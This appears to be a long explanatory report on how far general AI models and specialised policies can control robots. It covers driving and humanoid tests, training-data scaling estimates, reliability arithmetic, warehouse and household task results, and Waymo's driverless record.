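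The same mix of competence and slowness appeared when three researchers let general models drive a real Toyota Corolla round a course of cones in a car park, with a person at the wheel ready to brake. According to Srugim's *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי*, Astra finished the 134.7-metre course on its second attempt, in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. That is about 1.5 kilometres an hour, much slower than walking. The computing cost $7.74, roughly 500 times the price of the petrol for the distance.

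GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 all failed to finish the course. Most got stuck at the first bend because they failed to identify which side of a diagonal row of cones to drive on. In one run of about 190 seconds, the car moved for only 31 seconds and spent the rest waiting for instructions.

### A humanoid that can play the piano

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis published the newest test on 25 November. It uses a simulated version of the humanoid that nobody could get to stand up in July. This time separate software kept the robot balanced, while the nine models wrote and ran code to direct it through ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, they had five practice runs, from which they could save notes, and then ten scored attempts in changed surroundings.

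According to Laurente-Ticong, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71.0 with partial credit. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus.

No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts to load the dishwasher, the nine models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. A human operator has loaded a dishwasher by controlling the humanoid robot NEO, so the hardware is probably not the only difficulty, although the robots and conditions were different.

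Grasping was the main obstacle. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. When the testers added a fragile dish and told the models that it could break, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

Robots look more capable here when they get partial credit than when only completed jobs count. A robot that walks to the washing machine and picks up nothing may have done some of the steps, but it hasn't loaded any laundry.

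### Planning and contact

These results suggest that general models have become good at deciding what a robot should do but are still poor at making precise contact with objects. In RoboDojo's tasks, Astra did badly at inserting tubes into a rack, pouring liquid and catching things on a conveyor belt. When it tried to build a tower, it knocked over the blocks already standing as it reached for the next one.

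"Good at planning, bad at touching" doesn't fit every result. Astra succeeded 60 per cent of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into position, one of its best RoboDojo results, even though the task is nearly all contact and hardly any planning. No specialised policy reached 1 per cent. The task is forgiving, because a block that slides too far stays where it is and the robot can push it back. The robot can't undo a poured drink or a toppled tower in the same way. Whether the model has time to see and correct a mistake may therefore matter about as much as whether the task involves contact. This would also explain why a slow model can stand bottles upright but can't catch a moving object.

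Another possible explanation, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that Astra has a weak grasp of forces and collisions, though they say their results can't separate this from poor vision or a limited interface. The cause affects how long the lag will last, because engineers can improve an interface in weeks, as Robocurve did, while knowledge of how hard to squeeze may require recordings that don't yet exist. The Galbot Team found that Astra also struggled to coordinate the fingers' contacts when it controlled a robot hand directly, and either weak physical knowledge or poor vision and a limited interface could explain this. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) also cautions that most reports give only a partial picture of what Astra can do, because they cover particular benchmarks or settings.

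Better logic probably didn't produce the improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 was only about 10 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but it scored 29.1 on the humanoid test, compared with Astra's 46.1. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 71.0, although its gains on tests of professional and scientific work were much smaller. Robot skill has therefore risen in large steps that scores on logical tasks didn't predict.

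Better spatial reasoning is a more likely cause. OpenAI launched Astra with examples of three-dimensional models that Astra had made, including a house and a car transmission. Understanding Robots notes that these examples prompted people to ask whether Astra could control robots. This explanation weakens the claim that logical ability carries over by itself, but it helps the case for a short lag, because developers of general models seem to be getting robot skill from training they do for other reasons.

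### Using programming skill instead

Logical ability carries over to robotics most clearly in programming. A model that writes a robot's software, or trains a small policy to control it, can do its slow reasoning before the robot has to act.

In Anthropic's Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a four-legged robot about 20 times as fast as the previous year's best human team, which had help from Claude Opus 4.1. According to Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), the robot still failed at the last physical step, fetching the ball.

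Nvidia had more success using coding agents to train real robot arms. The agents proposed changes, tried them on the arms, studied the failures and kept whatever worked. The arms learned to sort pins, cut zip ties and push graphics cards into their slots. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports a success rate of 99 per cent, but this allowed up to eight attempts at each step. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44 per cent of them would reach the same rate, because the chance of eight failures in a row would be 0.56⁸, or about 1 per cent. But each retry made use of the previous failure, so the first-try rate could be higher or lower than 44 per cent.

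The speed is more impressive than the 99 per cent. One agent took close to five hours to master a task, and eight agents working in parallel took about two. The tasks required precise contact, which general models handle badly when they steer the arm themselves. The models used, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also older than Astra. These results support the argument that automated researchers could shorten the lag, at least for tasks that a robot can repeat and check many times without help.

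### OpenAI's reorganisation and the dispute over specialised models

OpenAI shut down its first robotics team in the summer of 2021 because a lack of training data was holding up progress, according to MIT Technology Review's *An OpenAI spinoff has built an AI model that helps robots learn* (2024). It built a new team in 2024. In November 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had dissolved this team too, moving the researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into its applied division.

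According to unwire.hk, OpenAI says its researchers expected at the start of the year that robots would need models built on video generators such as its own Sora, but then found that general models, including Astra, could control robots directly. A company spokesperson called the change a commitment to robotics rather than a retreat. OpenAI is developing its own humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to show publicly in 2027.

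Money may also have been a factor. Altman had told the company to drop side projects, and OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter. The stand it had booked at a robotics conference in Austin was reportedly empty. The reorganisation shows that OpenAI prefers general models, but it is weak evidence that they will prove better, since a company short of money might merge two teams anyway.

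Researchers disagree about whether robots will still need specialised models. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could both reason and move a robot very well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly and is far too large to run on board. A robot that depends on a distant data centre also needs a backup for when the connection drops. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon sees OpenAI's decision as a sign that the company no longer considers robotics a special problem, but he too thinks robots will need small specialised models on board.

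Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, has 3.3 billion adjustable values, while outside estimates put Astra's count in the trillions. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. When Robocurve had Claude Opus 5 put a block into a paper-covered bowl, the model removed the paper and succeeded, but took seven minutes. A specialised model from the company Generalist had done the same task in seven seconds.

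People at robotics companies stress what their robots have already learned. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also runs Walden Robotics, points to experience from factories, which AI laboratories may not have. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, thinks nobody can yet tell which existing model will dominate in the long run. He also told Understanding Robots that his company's results show that real generalisation comes from physical data, not only from the underlying language model. Both have a commercial interest in specialised models, as OpenAI does in general models.

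For the next few years, large general models and small models on the robot seem more likely to share the work than to replace each other. The large model can interpret the instruction, choose the object and notice when something has gone wrong, while the small one handles grip and balance. Developers might also train small models to copy what a large one does, as the researchers behind the driving test suggest for cars. If that works well, it will hardly matter whether a skill began in a general model. But a small model can't copy a skill the large one lacks, such as grasping laundry, so it will have to learn chores like that from people or from its own practice.

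## Whether robots can get enough training data

Over about thirty years, people put a vast amount of writing on the internet to inform, persuade and amuse each other, and AI developers could copy it almost for free. Physical movement rarely leaves such a record. Someone hanging out washing doesn't record the angle of each finger joint or how hard they squeeze the peg, so a company that wants this data has to pay for the equipment and for every hour of recording.

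Robots already at work are a limited source of training data. Factories had more than four million industrial robots in 2023, according to the blog essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, but most repeat one task in one place. A second year of recordings from such a robot would add hardly anything to the first.

### The 100,000-year gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings at the time held about one year of data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, collecting a ChatGPT-sized dataset for robots would take 100,000 years.

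He describes the calculation only in words, but it is easy to reconstruct. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes that an adult reads 300 words a minute and that each word makes about 1.3 tokens. With those figures:

- 300 × 1.3 × 60 = 23,400 tokens an hour
- 100,000 × 365 × 24 = 876 million hours
- 23,400 × 876 million ≈ 20.5 trillion tokens

Goldberg's figure therefore fits a training set of about 20 trillion tokens, read without sleep. In 2024, Meta reported training its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Reading that many would take 73,000 years without sleep, or 110,000 years at sixteen hours a day, so Goldberg's figure is the right order of magnitude.

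The comparison with robots is much weaker because human reading speed doesn't affect how much a neural network learns from an hour of robot data. If adults read twice as fast, the gap would shrink to 50,000 years, but robots would need just as many recordings.

Robot data is also repetitive. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, most of them nearly identical to the one before. The essay on a robot GPT therefore counts each picture as only one useful token, although a model would normally turn it into hundreds. Recordings also depend on the robot's body, unlike text, which is the same for every language model. The joint angles that lift a cup with one arm are wrong for a longer arm.

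Other differences make the gap look smaller. A robot policy can start from a general AI model, so it doesn't have to learn what a cup is from the recordings. And a twenty-year-old who can do most household chores has been awake for only about 117,000 hours, or thirteen years. People inherit much of their ability to learn movement, so this figure isn't a target for robots, but it shows that dexterity doesn't always take 876 million hours of experience. In a UC Berkeley News interview, which The Robot Report republished as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that robots will need much more data than language models because training them is more complex. He may be right, but nobody has measured how much they need.

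### What a fleet could record

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years also depends on collection never speeding up. If 10,000 robots each recorded 16 hours a day, they would produce 58.4 million hours of data a year (10,000 × 16 × 365). At that rate, they would collect 100,000 years of data, or 876 million hours, in 15 years, and 100,000 robots would do it in 18 months.

A Californian robotics executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains videos. That seems wrong if it means hours of footage. If each robot recorded about 16 hours a day, together they would produce 58 million hours a year, while YouTube has said that users upload more than 500 hours a minute, or about 263 million hours a year. Still, 58 million hours a year would be far more than any robotics company has announced.

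It would be hard to find enough for the robots to do all day. If people steer all 10,000 robots for 16 hours a day, the work takes two shifts, so the fleet needs 20,000 operators every day of the year. If the robots work unaided, they must already be good enough for somebody to want them around. Most of the recordings would also have to differ from each other, but robots moving boxes in similar warehouses would mostly record the same thing.

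The essay on a robot GPT reaches a more hopeful result by adding other kinds of data. It uses a lower target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's older Llama 2, and assumes that a robot produces useful data only a tenth of the time. One robot would then need about 70,000 years to reach the target, and a thousand robots would need 70 years. The essay also assumes ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for each robot-year. It divides the 70 years by ten twice to get 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

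The last step, dividing by 100, is too optimistic because it would be correct only if simulation and video multiplied each other's value. One year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years of data, so the 70 years should shrink to 3.3, and only if all three kinds are equally useful. That is still far shorter than the forecast of 100,000 years, but the difference comes entirely from assumptions that nobody has tested at this scale.

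### Recording people and working robots

Teleoperation produces the most directly usable data, because the recordings come from the same kind of robot that will do the job. But an operator who steers a robot for eight hours produces at most eight hours of data. Operators also usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so they move more slowly and less fluidly than they would with their own hands.

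Variety in robot training data has been as hard to get as volume. Open X-Embodiment, for a time the largest public collection, has about 3,800 hours of data, mostly from fixed laboratory scenes. AI Engineer (2025) describes a team that gathered about 10,000 hours of successful attempts in six months. The attempts covered hundreds of tasks but only tens of places, and the team needed another six months to extend its data to hundreds of scenes.

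A data factory concentrates this work in one building. The Shanghai company AgiBot opened a 3,000-square-metre factory in 2024, where operators steer robots through purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Rooms like these are easy to reset, but the staff have to invent every kind of mess themselves, including problems that happen by chance in a real kitchen, such as a jammed drawer.

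Companies can record the mess of real homes and workplaces by putting sensors on people. The San Francisco start-up Asimov pays people to wear sensors through their working day, and sometimes offers to cover a person's whole salary if the work is interesting enough. It also runs a cleaning service in which the cleaner wears sensors. The first three hours are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. Asimov apparently values a home it has already recorded less than a new one.

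Wearable sensors capture skilled human movement at its natural speed, but most record little of the force involved, and software has to translate the movement for a robot with different fingers. One solution to this mismatch is to make the two hands alike. Genesis AI (2026) has announced a robot hand with a matching data glove, and claims that its hardware "exactly matches the human hand". The claim comes from a press release and is hard to believe, because an exact match would need some 17,000 touch receptors.

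Recording people is probably cheap enough to do on a very large scale. At the $12 per usable hour that Maniformer pays for housework, 876 million hours would cost about $10.5 billion, roughly what OpenAI reportedly lost from operations in one quarter. Recording that much would take about 440,000 people working full-time for a year. It might be harder to find enough housework that isn't repetitive than to find enough people.

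Robots in commercial use produce data as a by-product of their work. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels, and he reports that they recorded 22 years of data (200,000 hours, according to the announcement of his talk at MIT LIDS) over four years while handling more than 100 million parcels. A few times an hour, a machine drops a parcel and a person helps. Ambi has since used the data for stacking parcels, a skill quite different from sorting them.

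Goldberg recommends this route for robotics in general. Engineers would first make a robot commercially useful with conventional methods, such as explicit geometry and physics, and the data it records would then help train the next skill. His two main examples are his own company and Waymo's taxis. Many of his colleagues would rather rely on data alone. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate on the question between six leading roboticists in Atlanta in May 2025. The method works best where a robot can already earn money doing a narrow job. It helps less with dressing a frail person, because no robot is already doing that job almost well enough and recording data as it works.

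Collections of training data have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. The table compares some of them with his 876 million hours. Scale AI reported its own figure, which appears in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, and Generalist reported the figures for its own GEN-0 and GEN-1.

| Collection | Source of the data | Hours | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Mostly laboratory robots | 3,800 | 230,000 times |
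| Scale AI, within one year | Various | 100,000 | 8,800 times |
| Ambi Robotics | Parcel-sorting robots | 200,000 | 4,400 times |
| GEN-0, November 2025 | Mainly people wearing devices | 270,000 | 3,200 times |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | People wearing devices | 500,000 | 1,750 times |
| Maniformer, autumn 2026 | People holding grippers | 1,000,000 | 880 times |

The shortfall in robot training data has fallen from a factor of about 100,000 to under 1,000 in little more than a year. Most of that drop comes from counting recordings of people, whereas Goldberg counted only recordings of robots. Whether the shortfall is shrinking that fast depends on how well robots can learn from recordings of people.

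### Video, simulation and world models

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, and much of it shows people cooking, folding and repairing things. To use it, software has to work out each finger's position in three dimensions from a flat picture. Software can estimate these positions, but the errors are often too large for a robot to copy the movement. Brooks's objection also applies, because video does not record what the hand felt.

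Computers can produce any quantity of simulated data, with exact positions and forces. MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* describes PhysicsGen, software that turns a few dozen virtual reality demonstrations into nearly 3,000 simulated ones for each robot. But the forces are exact only inside the simulation. Real forces depend on microscopic roughness, slight bending and the precise edge where a finger meets an object. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

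This is why robots trained in simulation learned acrobatics before dishwashing. A backflip depends mostly on the robot's own weight and motors, which engineers can measure, and the robot touches only a flat floor.

Even robots' acrobatics can mislead, because of what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot may rehearse a routine millions of times in a simulated hall that is always empty and level. It then performs the routine brilliantly on a real stage, but like a blindfolded gymnast, it doesn't react to its surroundings, because nothing in practice required it to. If there is a kerb, or a child runs across, it falls. A film of the performance doesn't show this weakness unless something goes wrong.

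Developers can teach a robot to deal with kerbs by adding random kerbs to the simulation, but they can't do this for hazards they haven't thought of. Many therefore hope to replace hand-built simulators with world models, which are neural networks trained on video to generate what would happen after each action. Waymo and Wayve already use world models to train self-driving cars on situations too rare or dangerous to stage.

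The best evidence for robots is from NVIDIA, which used generated video to make training data for twelve kinds of action that its teleoperated recordings didn't include. Its robot model GR00T N1.5 then succeeded at 38.3 per cent of these tasks, compared with 13.1 per cent for the earlier GR00T N1, which mostly repeated actions it already knew, such as picking up and putting down objects. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and the generated data may not explain the whole gain because the two models differ in other ways too.

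World models learn from videos, so they are unreliable in situations far from the ones they were trained on. Those are the situations in which robots most need practice. A model trained on few videos of wet laundry will generate wet laundry that looks right but falls wrongly. World models can generate more training data from a collection of real recordings, perhaps much more, but someone still has to make the recordings.

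### How much more data helps

Language models improve at a fairly predictable rate as their training data grows, which is why companies were willing to spend so much on larger ones. Several teams have now found similar "scaling laws" for robots. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the usual form:

$$L(D) = (D_c / D)^{\alpha}$$

*L* is the model's error when it predicts the next movement, *D* is the amount of training data, and *D_c* and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Starting from half a million hours of data, it would take 50 million hours to halve the error twice, which is nearly a year's work for the fleet of 10,000 robots.

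A model can get better at predicting movements without completing more tasks, so results on real robots matter more than prediction error. *EgoScale* (2026) measured both, training models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people and then testing them on a real robot. Prediction error fell by the same amount with each doubling of the data, a pattern that fit the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is perfect). Average task completion on the robot rose from 30 to 71 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. What models learn from recordings of people evidently transfers to robots to a useful degree.

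The result of extending this curve depends almost entirely on its assumed shape. Completion rose by about 9.5 percentage points each time the data doubled. If that continued, it would reach 99 per cent at about 155,000 hours, which is less data than Generalist already has. But a power law for the shortfall from 100 per cent, with α of about 0.29, passes through the same two endpoints and reaches 99 per cent at 1.9 billion hours, more than twice Goldberg's 100,000 years.

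Other studies support the slower curve. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law in AgiBot's data, which covers 217 everyday tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found the same for failure rates on three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole. General training alone therefore seems to require a very large amount of data to reach high reliability.

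Tasks that require more precision need far more data. *The Curse of Precision* finds that the logarithm of the number of demonstrations rises linearly with 1/(*P* − *c*), where *P* is the margin for error and *c* is a constant for the task. Suppose *c* is zero, a 2-millimetre margin takes 1,000 demonstrations, and a 1-millimetre margin takes 10,000. A half-millimetre margin would then take a million. For work this precise, adding a better sensor or a guide that steers the part into place may be much more worthwhile than recording more demonstrations.

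More varied data can reduce the amount needed. *Teach and Grow* (2026), in its overview of these laws, reports that new objects and places often help more than repetitions of the same scene, which fits Asimov's prices for cleaning. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that models did poorly when lighting and camera angles changed unless their training data included such changes. Hours of data are therefore a crude measure, and a smaller collection from many homes may be more useful than a larger one from a single building.

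*Teach and Grow* also points out that the published laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, or extra computation during a single attempt. They don't describe a robot that uses what it learned on one job to do the next. Goldberg's plan depends on that kind of learning, as do the plans of companies that hope to sell robots first and improve them later.

### Unfamiliar tasks and homes

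The boldest claims for data come from Generalist, which said in November 2025 that GEN-0 showed robotics was "no longer limited by data" and that the company was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. At that pace, reaching Goldberg's total of 876 million hours would take almost 1,700 years, so the claim can be true only if robots need far less data than that. Generalist also found that models with a billion adjustable values stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Some earlier robot models may therefore have been too small to benefit from more data.

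GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Its general training used no robot data, so it had never controlled the robot before it started learning a task. With about one hour of robot data per task, it reached 99 per cent success on several simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64 per cent on these tasks, and models without general training averaged 19 per cent.

The rise from 19 to 64 per cent is the better evidence that general data helps, because the main difference was whether the model had it. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and practised on the robot, so the last 35 points can't all be due to data. Generalist chose the tasks and says that others it tried did not reach 99 per cent. The model also had an hour of training on each task, so this tests fast learning rather than generalisation as roboticists usually mean it.

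Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can attempt a new task, such as twisting the lid off a jar, when given one demonstration and no further training. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time across ten tasks, and 83 per cent after brief training on five minutes of data for each. Generalist acknowledges that the tasks were short and simple. But a robot that can learn a skill from one demonstration would need far fewer recordings than one that has to practise every task, so the number of robots collecting data would matter much less.

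Physical Intelligence has put more emphasis on unfamiliar places. It trained its first model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, for tasks such as folding laundry. In April 2025 it tested π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data, where the robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms but made mistakes. The company reported that after training in about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained on that home. If this holds for harder chores, the number of homes a company must record is manageable.

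The next model, π*0.6, learned from its own practice and from people's corrections, which was mainly meant to make it more reliable. With π0.7 the company returned to unfamiliar tasks, including the air fryer, which turned out not to be entirely new to the model. As training collections grow, it becomes harder for anyone testing generalisation to be sure that a task is missing from the data.

All these results are the companies' own. On RoboDojo's generalisation tasks, which the policies' developers didn't choose, DM0.5 and GalaxeaVLA both succeeded less than 13 per cent of the time. Those are different models, tested in a simulator, so their scores don't contradict Generalist's or Physical Intelligence's, but they are a reason to expect lower scores when someone else picks the tasks. A convincing test would be simple to arrange. An outsider would choose the homes and chores after the company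 had finished training.

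## Reliability, speed and long tasks in real workplaces

A robot that succeeds in an unfamiliar kitchen still has to repeat that success the next day and then move on to the next chore. Employers want to know how many boxes a robot packs between mistakes, how long each box takes, and who corrects the mistakes. By these measures, robots are still far behind people in most manual jobs, although a few do well in warehouses.

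### How small errors add up

If each of a job's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The table gives this probability as a percentage.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 37 | 0.004 |
| 99.9% | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |

When a job gets ten times longer, the error rate per step has to fall tenfold to keep the same chance of finishing. All three robots in the table do well over ten steps, but over 1,000 steps the worst almost never finishes, while the best usually does.

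The formula underestimates a robot that can correct its mistakes. Suppose the robot can notice and undo a share *d* of its failures, and then retry the step once. The chance that the step still fails is (1 − *p*)(1 − *dp*). With *p* at 99 per cent and *d* at 90 per cent, that is about 0.11 per cent, and a job of 100 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 37. If *d* is only 50 per cent, the job succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Correcting mistakes can therefore help about as much as a tenfold cut in the failure rate of each step.

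Retrying doesn't fix an error that the robot makes every time. If its cameras can't detect clear glass, its second attempt to handle a glass bowl will fail like the first. A retry also can't help if the first attempt broke the bowl.

How reliable a robot needs to be also depends on whether one mistake spoils the rest of the job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and got 99.4 per cent of them right. About five came out badly, which a restaurant can tolerate. A robot with the same success rate on each step would finish a 100-step assembly job only 55 per cent of the time.

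Rivière and Denain give the robot's speed as about 60 per cent of a person's. But the robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, so at that ratio a person would need about a minute for each. That seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

### Robots in warehouses

Warehouse picking is the clearest case of robots handling objects reliably for paying customers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that success rates there are above 99 per cent, and possibly 99.9 per cent. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that takes goods from storage and stows them, handles items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. When it can't manage an item, it calls a person.

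The number of people such a warehouse needs depends largely on whether its robots succeed at 99 or 99.9 per cent of picks. At one pick every ten seconds, a robot makes 2,880 picks in an eight-hour shift, so it fails about 29 times at 99 per cent and 3 times at 99.9. If a person takes two minutes to fix each failure, one attendant can look after about eight of the less reliable robots or eighty of the more reliable ones.

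Vulcan has an easy workplace, though. It operates in an area closed to people and can barely move. Reliability also drops as objects get more awkward. Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeed 95 per cent of the time when folding T-shirts and shorts, but only 75 per cent of the time with harder items such as jeans.

In May 2026 a journalist from Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take boxes off shelves and drop them into a chute for delivery workers. It took around 40 seconds per box, or 90 boxes an hour, although Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast. The company also had to train the robot on every new product. This is workable in a warehouse where the products rarely change, but it means the robot had not learned to handle boxes in general, even though they are among the easiest objects to grip.

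Rivière and Denain think slowness holds robots back less than difficulty with new objects and places, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At those hours, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person can do as much as that person does in an eight-hour shift. But they estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower, so a business might need up to four robots to replace one worker. The argument is stronger for homes, where few people mind if chores like laundry take several hours.

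### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set fifteen household tasks for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He wanted to correct the impression that a robot that can fold laundry can do almost anything. The tasks covered doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet or greasy cleaning, and most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. Holson expected it to take a year or a year and a half for robots to manage the hardest.

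Physical Intelligence's robots completed ten of the tasks in a test for humanoid robots in about three and a half months. They unlocked a door with a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts eleven, apparently including peeling an orange with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. Because an outsider chose the tasks, this is better evidence than most company demonstrations, but the company trained its robots on each task after seeing the list.

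According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data. A comparison model trained on the new data but without general robot training never completed a task. According to Understanding AI, the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

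A success rate of 52 per cent is further from usable than it sounds. If making a sandwich takes ten independent steps, a robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time gets each step right about 94 per cent of the time. To get the whole sandwich right 99 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, which means making about one-sixtieth as many errors. Some of that improvement may come easily, since Physical Intelligence says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate. Holson worries more about changed surroundings. He told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generalisation seems to take ten times as much data.

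Still, the results changed Holson's mind. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots used only cameras. A wrist camera shows how far the rubber fingers bend or the bread sinks under the knife, and the robot's policy can infer the force from that. This counts against the strongest form of Brooks's argument about touch. Holson used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away, and now says at least six.

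Benjie Holson published fifteen harder tasks in January 2026, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. The tasks include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a duvet into its cover, and sorting a hand of playing cards while holding them. A robot may take up to ten times as long as Holson did, which allows 46 minutes for the duvet but doesn't make the egg easier to catch.

More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of these tasks, and none seems to have followed by early December. This contrasts sharply with the first set, though part of the reason may be that companies were busy with other things. Some of the tasks also build on what robots could already do. For instance, Physical Intelligence's robots had made beds in unfamiliar homes, although Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

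Even the tasks that Holson considers long, such as frying an egg and taking out the rubbish, take a person no more than five minutes, whereas fitting a kitchen can take days. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can keep track of up to 15 minutes of work by condensing its observations into text.

Theophile Gervet, president of Genesis AI, isn't worried about long tasks. He expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning, while robotics companies supply skills that last five or ten minutes. The tests in which a general model and a specialised one did better together give his view some support. But people often discover halfway through a step that the plan is wrong, as when a screw won't hold because the wall behind the cabinet is rotten. If one model plans and another does the work, information about such problems has to get back to the planning model.

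### Stairs, doors and moving slowly

For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a journalist asked two leading roboticists whether their humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," answered Jonathan Hurst, whose company makes the robot Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas at Boston Dynamics until recently, didn't think the problem was "totally solved" either. Their robots can probably climb a particular staircase or open a particular door, but handling every staircase and door reliably is still difficult.

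Much of the trouble comes from how robots handle force. Most learned policies specify where the robot's limbs should go without directly controlling how hard they push. If a door is a centimetre closer than the robot's cameras suggest, a stiff arm pushes hard into it. Engineers have known for more than forty years how to prevent this by programming the arm to behave like a spring, soft in the direction of the surface and stiffer along it. But this method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings, so it works well in a factory and badly in an unfamiliar house.

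Many robots avoid the problem by moving slowly. At half the speed, an unexpected knock has a quarter of the energy, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, and the robot has twice as long to react. This is partly why Atlas handles car parts slowly but dances easily when it touches only the floor. Speed and reliability are therefore partly the same problem. A robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at a quarter of human speed would probably fail more often if its makers simply sped it up to human speed.

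Kuindersma doesn't believe that useful autonomous humanoids will ever manage by controlling position alone.

### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest record of any kind of robot in moving from impressive demonstrations to public service. Waymo, which began as a Google project, was driving on public roads in 2009. Several companies promised driverless cars for about 2020 and missed the date, though Waymo opened a small driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix that year. It has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Counting from 2009, Waymo took eleven years to open its first driverless service and thirteen to offer one in a dense city.

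Oh (2026) reports that Waymo then grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. But FutureSearch (2026) reports that Waymo's spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" in mid-November, so the company will probably miss that target.

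Waymo's mileage has grown by about half since the spring. However, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of the distance they drove from July to September.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven some 271 million miles without a driver in the five areas the company analyses. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95 per cent reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Because the count is so small, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 85 to 99 per cent. Crashes that set off an airbag are more common, and Waymo had 82 per cent fewer of those.

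These are Waymo's own calculations, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Even so, the gap is large enough that the cars are very probably safer than the typical driver where they operate.

In California, remote staff still assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in those three months, about four times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. Because a car can pull over and get help from staff, it doesn't have to solve every problem itself, just as Vulcan doesn't have to grip every item.

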